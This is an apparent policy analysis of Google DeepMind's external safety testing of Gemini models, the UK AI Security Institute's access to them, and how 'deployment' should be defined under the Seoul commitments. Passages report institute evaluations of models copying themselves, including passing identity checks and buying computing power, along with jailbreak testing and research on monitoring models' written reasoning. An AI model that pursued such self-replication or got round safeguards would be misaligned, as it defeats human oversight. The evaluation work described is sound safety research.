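| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | None | None | Autonomy, weapons, hacking, societal risks | Short summaries for most areas, without scores | 84 |
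| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | None | None | Weapons, hacking, deception | Interim results on weapons and hacking | 0 |

Google's accounts of outside testing became more detailed and came sooner after release, except for Gemini 2.0. For 2.5 Pro, Google described how testers had set up their exercises and broadly what they concluded. For Deep Think, it published this information on release day and disclosed that some work was unfinished. Google deserves credit for this improvement, because outsiders can at least criticise a test if they know how it worked.

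It is much less clear whether the amount of testing increased. In its reports on both Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that a "small set" of groups had access for "a number of weeks". It never gave the number of groups, the hours they worked or the number of attempts they made. A longer account of the testing doesn't necessarily mean that more testing took place.

Google kept broadly the same subject headings for outside testing from 1.0 Ultra to 2.5 Pro, but the work under them changed. Under autonomy, the emphasis moved from self-copying to deception and sabotage. Under societal risks, it moved from bias, neutrality and factual accuracy to radicalisation and threats to democracy. Google may have moved some of the earlier subjects to its internal tests, or outsiders may have continued to study them without Google mentioning it.

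The timing of outside testing may have become worse. Outsiders were testing Ultra before Google released it to the public. For 2.5 Pro, they mainly tested a version that came after the first public release, and Google released Deep Think before they had finished testing it. These are only three cases, and Google may have arranged earlier tests that it did not describe, but they are a good reason not to treat a longer report as proof of earlier or more thorough testing.

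## Did the UK institute get Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release?

In August 2025 Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after 25 March, the day it first released the model to the public. Google had left the question of pre-release access unanswered since April. It answered while defending itself against 60 British parliamentarians who accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

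### What Google disclosed between March and June

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "Experimental" on 25 March 2025. It claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and within days made it available to hundreds of millions of free users. Google published nothing about safety tests at the time.

Fortune reporters asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British institute or its American counterpart. A Google DeepMind spokesperson first replied on 2 April, citing "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google uses "assurance evaluations" for tests by its own evaluators who work outside the team developing the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that the statement did not address the question about governments. They added that Google had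 given earlier generations of Gemini to the British institute. At that point, Google had neither confirmed nor denied that any outsider had seen the model.

The first model card followed on 16 April. In it, Google wrote that it had done evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release", but it mentioned no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release. He said Google might instead have finished but be holding back the results until all its users had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

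Google first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version, but it did not name them. The next revision, dated 9 May, mentioned them only in the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google wrote there that it tested for these dangers both internally and through "third party external testers", and that the external testers covered chemistry. It did not give their results or say when they did the testing.

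The May card still describes Google's evaluations and red-teaming, but it omits the April card's words "prior to release". This may be ordinary editing, since the May card covers two versions of the model, but the phrase was the April card's clearest assurance that testing came before release.

In the June technical report, Google wrote more about outside testers but again mentioned no government. Nothing Google had published by then showed whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, or when.

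### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, published *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It lists Google's statements and silences by date and calls for a protest on 30 June.

A parliamentary question asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, answering for the science department on 7 July, said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was talking to Google DeepMind and other developers about their safety frameworks (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Google*, 2025). Clark did not assess Google's compliance or say whether the institute had the model, although the department could presumably have found out, since the institute is part of it.

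The letter was published on 29 August. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures, and 60 had signed by then. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them are Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but singled out Google because it was nearby, in London.

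The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". Their complaint was that it had released the model without a safety report, had then published a card with no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and had refused to confirm whether government agencies took part. They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" as the point at which the public can use a model.
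2. Publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

The parliamentarians wanted to know who had tested the model and when. They did not ask Google to promise the institute access to models before their public release, which is understandable because they did not know when they wrote the letter that the institute had received the model late.

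### Google's reply

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said the company's models go through safety checks by the UK institute and other third parties "as part of our development process" and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same statement.

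In its reply, Google confirmed for the first time that the British government had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which it had not identified in the model cards or the technical report.

The critics' complaint was partly about timing, which the quoted statement does not address. The phrase "as part of our development process" suggests checks on an unfinished model, but Google was still developing 2.5 Pro while millions of people used it, so the testing could have come after the public release. TIME reported, paraphrasing Google, that the institute received the model after 25 March, but gave no reason for the delay.

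The reply was also unclear about which models it covered. "Gemini 2.5" is a family that includes the smaller 2.5 Flash, and Google had said in its June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, that it had not arranged external safety testing for its Flash models. Either Google had arranged some since June or the spokesperson meant only 2.5 Pro.

### Testing the charge against the Seoul text

The case against Google, as PauseAI and the parliamentarians made it, can be broken into four claims:

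1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model, and Google deployed it on 25 March.
2. Google did not adequately involve outsiders before that date.
3. It therefore fell short of commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment.
4. It broke commitment VIII by not explaining whether governments were involved.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly a frontier model, since Google was advertising that it beat its rivals. Whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment is a separate question. The rest of this analysis assumes that it does, because otherwise most of the accusation about access would not hold.

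Google told TIME that the institute got the model "only after" its release. This is good evidence that the institute had no earlier access, because Google had no obvious motive to invent an admission that hurt its case. The evidence about private testers is weaker, because "only after" referred to the institute and TIME gave no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis. In its June report, Google said that its outside groups had tested "early versions" of its Pro models, but the only version of 2.5 Pro it identified, Preview 05-06, came after the March release. Outside testing before 25 March therefore seems unlikely, but the record does not rule it out.

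The wording of the commitments helps Google most on the claim about commitment I, which obliges the company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it ran its own tests in time, but it is unclear how much those tests covered. In the May card, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. It then reported results for 2.5 Pro itself but did not date them, so it may have relied partly on the Gemini 2.0 results when it released the model. However, the April card listed evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the work done, in a passage about testing before release.

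The commitment only required Google to consider outsiders' results "as appropriate", so the lack of early access did not in itself break it. PauseAI seems to have recognised this, since it accused Google of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment.

PauseAI's charge under commitment VIII is much stronger. Google had to explain how, "if at all", outside actors "such as governments" take part in assessing its models. By June it had explained quite fully how private groups took part. But it had published nothing about governments' role that was specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had not answered when journalists asked directly. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. In April, Nolan and Kahn had called Google only "potentially in violation".

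The fairest reading is that Google failed to meet commitment VIII on governments from March until August, and met it only in part after that. Google could argue that the commitment sets no deadline, so its August answer still counts, or that it asks for an account of the company's general process rather than a list of testers for each model. Neither defence is very convincing. An explanation five months after release is no use to someone deciding in April whether to rely on the model. Google had also said little about the role of governments in its general process. The framework then in force provided for informing authorities about a dangerous model, but not for letting them test one. In August, Google confirmed that the institute had the model but did not explain what part the institute played in assessing it.

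### Was the missing access worse than the missing paperwork?

Google's admission supports a more serious charge than the parliamentarians made. The institute exists largely to find dangers before the public has a model, so access after release defeats much of its purpose. If Google did not give the institute 2.5 Pro in time, it probably did not give it to any other outsider either. On this view, Google's main failure was releasing what was arguably the most capable model available without anyone outside the company having tested it, and the late model card was a symptom of that failure.

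This seems right on the substance. A company can publish a missing explanation after a model's release, but by then it is too late for pre-release testing. The gap also mattered more for this model than for most, because it crossed an alert threshold for hacking in Google's own tests. And it looks like a step backwards if Zach Stein-Perlman's May 2024 review was correct that the institute was "apparently" among the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro before deployment.

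Even if the institute did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, the conclusion that nobody else outside Google did is a guess, though a reasonable one. Testing after release also has some value, because it can catch a problem while the company can still add protections or withdraw the model. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tests models "both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

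This charge is also harder to base on the Seoul text than the charge of secrecy is. It best fits earlier wording, the "early or priority access" that Rishi Sunak announced in 2023. Access that begins after public release is not early, and Google has not disclosed any special terms that would make it "priority" access.

### What is still unknown

The largest gap is the date access began. Going by Google's answer to TIME, it was between 25 March and 29 August 2025. The stable version of 2.5 Pro came out during that period, on 17 June.

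It matters whether the institute got the model before or after 17 June. If it got the model in April or May, its findings could have shaped the stable version, and Google could fairly say that the government had tested the model before its full launch. If access began in July, the public had each version before the British government did.

The few clues are inconclusive. Google didn't mention governments in June, which might mean that the institute had not started testing, but the institute could easily have worked outside the paid programme Google was describing. The model card of 28 April mentions testers without naming them, so it doesn't help much either. Those testers were at work, or at least under contract, before Google released Preview 05-06, unless Google was only describing its usual practice.

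Google has not disclosed which version the UK institute received, whether the filters were on, how long the institute had to test it, or what it found. Google's replies did not mention the American institute, so it is unclear whether the US government tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at all.

The British government is unlikely to fill these gaps. In January 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether the institute had received early access to models from four of Google's competitors. Citing commercial and security sensitivities, Narayan said the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google is freer to disclose such details. It confirmed the institute's access to 2.5 Pro when a magazine pressed it, and it could also publish the date.

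## Does an experimental or preview release count as deployment?

At Seoul, Google promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before "deploying" it, but the text it signed does not define that word. Gemini 2.5 Pro could be counted as deployed on 25 March 2025, when the public could first use it, or 84 days later, on 17 June, when the stable version came out. Most of the outside testing Google has described came too late if the first date counts, but most of it came in time if the second does.

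### Google's release stages

Google lists Gemini models in experimental, preview and stable versions. It defines these stages mainly for developers, who use Gemini through an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model.

Experimental models are the least settled case. According to Google's October 2024 guide *Experimental models*, they were open to all API users but not meant for finished products that customers rely on. Google could swap one for another without notice and did not guarantee that any would become stable. It released them to gather feedback and get updates to developers quickly, but also to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", which is closer to publicity than to testing.

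Developers may use a preview model in production, according to Google's current list of models. Google usually charges for it, may limit how heavily they can use it, and gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing it. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, instead intends previews for test environments unless it states otherwise, and says the average preview lasts about six months. The distinction between experimental and preview releases has also been unclear, since in 2024 the menu in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, labeled experimental models "Preview".

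Stable models, which Google also calls generally available, usually don't change, and Google recommends them for most finished products.

Google also releases some models only to people it selects. Google Cloud describes "early access" as an invitation-only trial, sometimes under confidentiality terms, of prototypes that it may never release. Google DeepMind's newer *Fairwind Program* gives "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies, early access to advanced models so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers have similar tools. Because these users do real security work with the models, a Fairwind release looks more like a small launch than a prototype trial.

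### Google's own definition of deployment

The glossary of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines external deployments as releases "to entities outside of Google", from small private releases to public ones. The definition does not depend on whether Google charges for the model or calls it experimental.

Google's own assessment of a new frontier model is also due by the model's first external deployment. Google reassesses a later version only if it has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Versions that get their basic abilities mainly from the same original training run count as one model. Under these definitions, an experimental public release is plainly a deployment, and the stable release that follows is usually a newer version of a model Google has already deployed.

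Google added the glossary only in April 2026, so it can't settle what the company meant when it signed the Seoul text in 2024 or released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The rule also covers Google's own assessment, not outside testing. It allows an exemption for "low-risk" releases, which the glossary defines as small, private releases to particular groups.

The glossary also includes internal deployment, when only Google's employees can use a model. Some internal use counts as high-risk, such as automating AI research. For models that reach the levels concerned with AI research or loss of human control, Google requires an internal review before high-risk internal use as well as before external release.

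The Seoul text therefore leaves open whether deployment begins when staff start using the model, when the first outside users get it, when the general public can use it, when the company starts charging, or when the company calls it stable.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the "experimental" explanation

According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch, a technology news site, on 3 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because Google considered it an "experimental" release. That explanation was about the missing model card and doesn't show that Google thought it could also skip testing.

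The explanation was out of date within a day. On 4 April, Google announced in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* a paid "public preview" with higher usage limits, and kept the experimental version free. Both versions had the same date, 03-25, in their names, and PauseAI calls them "essentially the same". According to the limits the programmer Simon Willison recorded at the time, free API users could send five requests a minute and 25 a day, while the biggest customers could send 2,000 a minute with no daily cap.

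Google's API changelog lists new previews on 6 May and 5 June and the stable version on 17 June. Google wrote in a developer post titled *Gemini 2.5* that the stable model had "no changes from the 06-05 preview", so the public had been using the final model for 12 days before Google called it stable.

There is a reasonable case for not counting early releases as deployment. Google learns from them how people use a model, and says this informs its wider releases. It also put out three dated versions of 2.5 Pro in 84 days, while its outside testers typically needed weeks, so requiring them to finish testing every version would have delayed each one. And because Gemini runs on Google's servers, the company can withdraw a model from everyone at once. It shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview in March 2026 with 11 days' notice.

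None of this changes what someone could do with the model on 25 March. The label makes no difference to a person seeking help with a weapon, and 25 free requests a day are enough for a long conversation. Google can't take back answers the model has already given, even if it later switches the model off. Google's own framework also has a solution to the problem of frequent updates, which is to assess the model thoroughly before its first release and again only when its abilities grow enough to matter. If Google can do this with its own tests, it could ask outside testers to do the same.

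The claim that the stable version was nearly the same as the early ones holds for the June preview, but Google had updated the model twice since March and described the May version as better at writing code. Even so, a model's increasing capability is a poor reason to delay outside testing until the stable release.

### Why "stable" is a weak test

A company can leave a model in preview for as long as it likes. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down 111 days later without releasing a stable version. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview in mid-October 2026, nearly eight months after its launch. Google had also dropped Gemini 2.0 Pro in 2025 while it was still experimental, in favour of 2.5 Pro.

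If only a stable release counted as deployment, Google would never have deployed Gemini 3 Pro, which it advertised as "state-of-the-art". Google released that model only as a preview, but in January 2026 it switched "gemini-pro-latest", the name developers use to get the newest Pro model automatically, to that preview. By the same standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, would count as deployed, because Google released them as generally available, with no public preview in the log.

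Whether Google charges for a model is a better test of deployment than whether it calls the model stable, because heavy paid use lets an attacker do far more with it. But a free release usually reaches more people than a paid one, and under the charging test a company could give away a dangerous model indefinitely without "deploying" it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting from the first paid release instead of the first free one moves the deployment date by only ten days.

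### Gemini 4 Argon: selected users first

Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case because Google did not release it to the public first. On 30 September 2026, Google announced the model and began releasing it to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the launch. Google said that the model's level of capability required a phased release and that it was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers. The defenders and Google's internal teams were to get a version without the safeguards against hacking, since those would block much legitimate security work.

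*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider launch on 13 October, with access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Pro and Ultra subscribers got the model in the Gemini app and Google Search. Google published its safety report at the same time, along with the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). By the next day, Google listed Argon as stable. Argon never had a public experimental or preview stage, so Google could not use the argument it had made in April 2025.

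Google was on time if deployment means public access, and 13 days late if it means the first use by outsiders. The limited Fairwind release is easier to defend than a free experimental one, because its users were vetted and were trying to fix security flaws that each day of delay would have left open for longer. It may also fit Google's "low-risk" exemption.

However, these users received the model in its most dangerous form, without hacking safeguards. Zorz reported that internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards being prepared for the wider launch, but those tests are weak evidence about a version without them. Google protected that version mainly by choosing who could use it. An attacker who stole a defender's account could have gained a strong hacking tool with no filters. For a release like this, outside testers would do more good by measuring what the model can do than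 by attacking filters it doesn't have.

Google's staff were using Argon even earlier. According to Zorz, by the time of the announcement Argon agents had freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres and replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder. If staff use counts as deployment, Google deployed Argon on an undisclosed date before 30 September.

### How the verdict changes

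The table applies each definition to both models. It uses the first model card for 2.5 Pro, published on 16 April 2025, and the safety report for Argon.

| Deployment begins when... | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card | Gemini 4 Argon | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model | Date not disclosed | More than 22 days late | Date not disclosed | More than 13 days late |
| The first outside users get it, not counting testers | 25 March 2025 | 22 days late | 30 September 2026 | 13 days late |
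| The general public can use it, free or paid | 25 March 2025 | 22 days late | 13 October 2026 | On the day |
| Google charges for it | 4 April 2025 | 12 days late | 13 October 2026, unless the defenders paid | On the day |
| Google calls it stable | 17 June 2025 | 62 days early | By 14 October 2026 | On the day or a day early |

"Late" here means after deployment, which is the standard Google's critics apply. The Seoul text sets no date for publishing a risk assessment, so a late document doesn't prove a late test. Whether the private groups tested 2.5 Pro late also depends on which release counts as deployment. They mainly tested the 6 May preview, so their testing was late if deployment means the public release or the date Google first charged for the model, but early if it means the stable version. The UK institute's testing can't be dated as exactly because Google has not disclosed when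 the institute's access began.

Google's record on 2.5 Pro is good only if deployment means the "stable" release. Its record on Argon looks good under every definition except the two that count releases before the public one.

### Carbon and Neon

Google followed the same sequence with Gemini 4 Carbon as with Argon. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 Google gave the model to selected Fairwind defenders and said a broad release would follow once it had gathered feedback and worked on the safeguards. That day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its index of model ability, with 59 points to 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

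Google released Gemini 4 Carbon more widely 13 days later, on 10 November, to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) calls the earlier stage for defenders a "limited preview". For those 13 days, people outside Google were using a model at the top of a public ranking, but Google had not yet deployed it under a definition that requires public access.

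Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a less powerful model, in a different order. It announced the model on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). According to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Neon*, paying users got the ordinary version immediately, and a security version was to reach Fairwind defenders over the following days. So for outside testing of the Gemini 4 generation, what Google calls a release now matters less than who receives the model and with which safeguards.

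### Possible fixes

The parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind in August 2025 proposed the simplest fix, defining deployment as the point when the public can use a model. This would settle the dispute over 2.5 Pro against Google, but it would not cover the Fairwind releases of Argon and Carbon.

Requiring external testing before anyone outside Google first gets access to a model would cover both experimental and preview releases. Google already uses first outside access as the trigger for its own assessments, so it would only have to extend the rule to external testing. Access for testers would have to be exempt, because otherwise nobody outside the company could test a model before deployment. The US executive order of June 2026 offers a precedent, since it lets federal testers have a model before other trusted partners do. Google said at the Argon launch that it was taking part in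 this voluntary process.

The "low-risk" exemption would also need tightening, because its current wording could cover both a release to a dozen testers with the filters on and a release to hospitals and telecoms companies with the filters off. Google could limit the exemption to releases with a small number of users and exclude any version without its normal safeguards.

This stricter rule would also slow down defenders. If outside testing took a month, a hospital would wait that long for a tool that could find holes in its software, and attackers might meanwhile use a rival's model to look for the same holes. Splitting the testing into two stages would reduce the delay. Outsiders could measure dangerous abilities before the first trusted users get a model, then test the public safeguards while those users work with it. Google could publish a short dated note at the first stage, naming who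 had tested the model, and leave the full safety report for the public launch, as it did with Argon.

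## What does the UK AI Security Institute get from Google DeepMind?

The UK AI Security Institute gets access to Google's models, sometimes before their public release, and has had a research partnership with Google DeepMind since December 2025. It has no legal right to either. Google has not published a list of the models it has shared, so the evidence comes from press reports, parliamentary answers and brief statements by Google and the institute.

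### Early access in 2024

The UK government's November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, lists Google DeepMind among the institute's first partners. The government also limited the institute's role from the start. The institute would not declare any system "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", according to a statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted at the time.

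The institute reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing systems before their deployment. That month the Financial Times reported on its dealings with AI companies. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short summary of that report, says the institute had access to unreleased models "like Gemini Ultra from Google". Google released Ultra on 8 February, which is consistent with the institute having had early access. This is the clearest public sign that the institute had access to a Gemini model before its release, though it doesn't show that the institute had finished testing the model.

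In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. He named neither the model nor its developer. Gemini Ultra is an obvious candidate, but the institute has not confirmed it.

The companies were already uneasy about the arrangement and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. Unnamed sources close to the companies stressed that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests, according to China Daily's account of the Financial Times report. The government responded that it would share its findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to act on any risks before launch, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

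According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in late April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

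On this evidence, Google was ahead of its rivals in early 2024. But companies and the institute rarely discuss tests of unreleased models, so Politico may have missed some. It is also unclear how much access Google gave the institute. The best clue is from May 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a review that Google gave its outside testers "minimal" access.

Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, and that officials listed Google among the companies that had come forward. A few months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving it to the institute, so early access in 2024 did not guarantee early access to later models.

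### The partnership of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Google and the British government announced a wider partnership. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It lasts 36 months, is voluntary and "not legally binding", and commits neither side financially. Google and the institute each published a shorter announcement, and the three texts differ.

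| Subject | Isaac and Larter, for Google | UK government | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to Google's "proprietary models, data and ideas" for research | "Priority technical access to its frontier models" | Shared "data and ideas"; models not mentioned |
| Research topics | Monitoring models' reasoning, social and emotional effects, economic effects | Safety, security and societal resilience | Monitoring models' reasoning, economic effects |
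| Contact between staff | Joint research and technical discussions | Exchange of technical information | Dedicated work between the two teams |
| Publications | Joint reports | Not mentioned | Joint publications |
| Access before release | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |

The first research topic is a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If researchers can rely on this text, they may be able to catch a model planning something harmful. The second is what Google calls "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. For the third, researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and use the results to help predict long-term effects on jobs.

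The memorandum also provides for Google and the institute to exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, on economic effects and on new security risks. Google's information could be valuable because a company sees its own models' abilities months before outsiders do, but Google did not say how often it would report or how much detail it would give.

Neither Google's post about the partnership nor the government's memorandum promises that the institute can evaluate models before their release, though some machine-written summaries of the post claim this. The closest wording is "priority technical access", with no date given. Elsewhere, the memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaEvolve, which seems to mean that they get access before most others. In 2023 Rishi Sunak announced "early or priority access" to models, but the 2025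 text omits "early".

AISI wrote in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* that the new agreement "builds on" its existing work with Google on testing. William Isaac of Google DeepMind said the partnership was more about future questions than current models (Kahn 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). So the institute may well get models before release, but it would get them under separate voluntary arrangements whose terms neither side has published.

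### What the institute does with a model

The institute usually accesses a model through an API. In some cases it gets a checkpoint before public release, or one with different safeguards from the public version. It often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and it warns that it may underestimate what a model can do as a result. It normally runs each task ten times, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next try.

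The UK AI Security Institute described its methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems.

The institute sorts hacking tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By 2025 the best models completed half of them, and one had solved some tasks that normally require ten years of human experience. The institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps into one attack. In 2025 models did poorly on the harder stages. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

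In chemistry and biology, the institute asks models not only to answer exam questions but also to write step-by-step laboratory protocols. It grades these out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential part is missing. Researchers carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades. In another study, people without a science background wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus in the laboratory). Those using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with those using only the internet. This is a much better measure of danger than a quiz score because it compares the model with what an attacker already has.

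To test safeguards, the institute's staff measure how long it takes them to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. They found that safeguards were usually stronger for biological questions than for others, and that some recent systems could be jailbroken with simple, publicly available techniques. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. Gemini's steady gains on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how strong its filters are.

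To test autonomy, the institute checks whether a model could copy itself without help. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

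The institute passes its findings to the companies so they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Google therefore gets expert testing, and the institute gets to study models before release, which it could not otherwise do.

### Has the institute published a result for Gemini?

No title or summary in the institute's index of blog posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, mentions a Gemini model. AISI has published posts on tests of other developers' models, including OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, several of Anthropic's Claude models, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Some of these tests took place before release, including those of o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024.

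The index suggests that the institute has not published a dedicated evaluation of any Gemini model, though it has done so for several rivals. Gemini results could still appear in posts with general titles, such as one from 2026 on how seven unnamed models performed in cyber ranges. Google has also confirmed that the institute did test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The *Trends Report* can't fill this gap because the institute left out the names of models and companies. The two systems in its safeguard comparison may or may not include a Gemini model. A hospital choosing between Gemini and a competitor would learn that some safeguards are much weaker than others, but not which models have the weaker ones. The charts also place each model at its original release date, even where the institute tested a later checkpoint, so readers can't use them to work out whether Google shared a model early.

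There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The institute wanted to show general trends without ranking companies, and publishing a weakness could help attackers before the developer had fixed it. The secrecy also extends to other companies. Ministers refuse to discuss which models the institute can access, and in March 2026 they gave the same answer about xAI's Grok as they had given about other companies' models in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

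These reasons do not explain why the institute has named Claude and GPT models in its results but apparently not Gemini. Google may have objected to publication, the institute may have received Gemini models too late for a full study, or its results may have been unremarkable. Neither side has given a reason. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, so speed alone cannot be the obstacle.

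### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take legislation. By November 2024, when Hersey described the institute as not yet having statutory powers, the government had promised such legislation.

The government has also not identified a power to stop a release. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked what it could do if the institute judged that a model might seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In the answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned procurement rules and existing laws on chemical and biological incidents but nothing that would delay or block the model. Procurement rules could stop a government department from buying Gemini, but everyone else could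 still use it.

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but by Google's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an earlier case.

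Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House reversed its decision in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

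Kelly names only OpenAI and Anthropic, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri refer more loosely to "the frontier labs", so it's unclear whether Google received the same request. It could certainly have received one, since it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during the interruption. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the company that signed the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

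Google DeepMind's London headquarters probably helps the institute informally, for example by making meetings and hiring easier. It also gives British politicians a local company to put public pressure on, as PauseAI UK's campaign showed. But it has not guaranteed early access to models. Google DeepMind was ahead of its American rivals in providing that access in 2024, then withheld it for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. In between, the institute published pre-release tests of American models.

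### Does the closeness threaten the institute's independence?

The institute has no legal powers, so it needs companies to trust it. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The institute also needs people who understand how companies build these models, and many of those people have worked for the companies. It recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and says its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior former employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Joint research could also make the institute better at testing, for example by teaching its staff how far they can trust Gemini's written reasoning.

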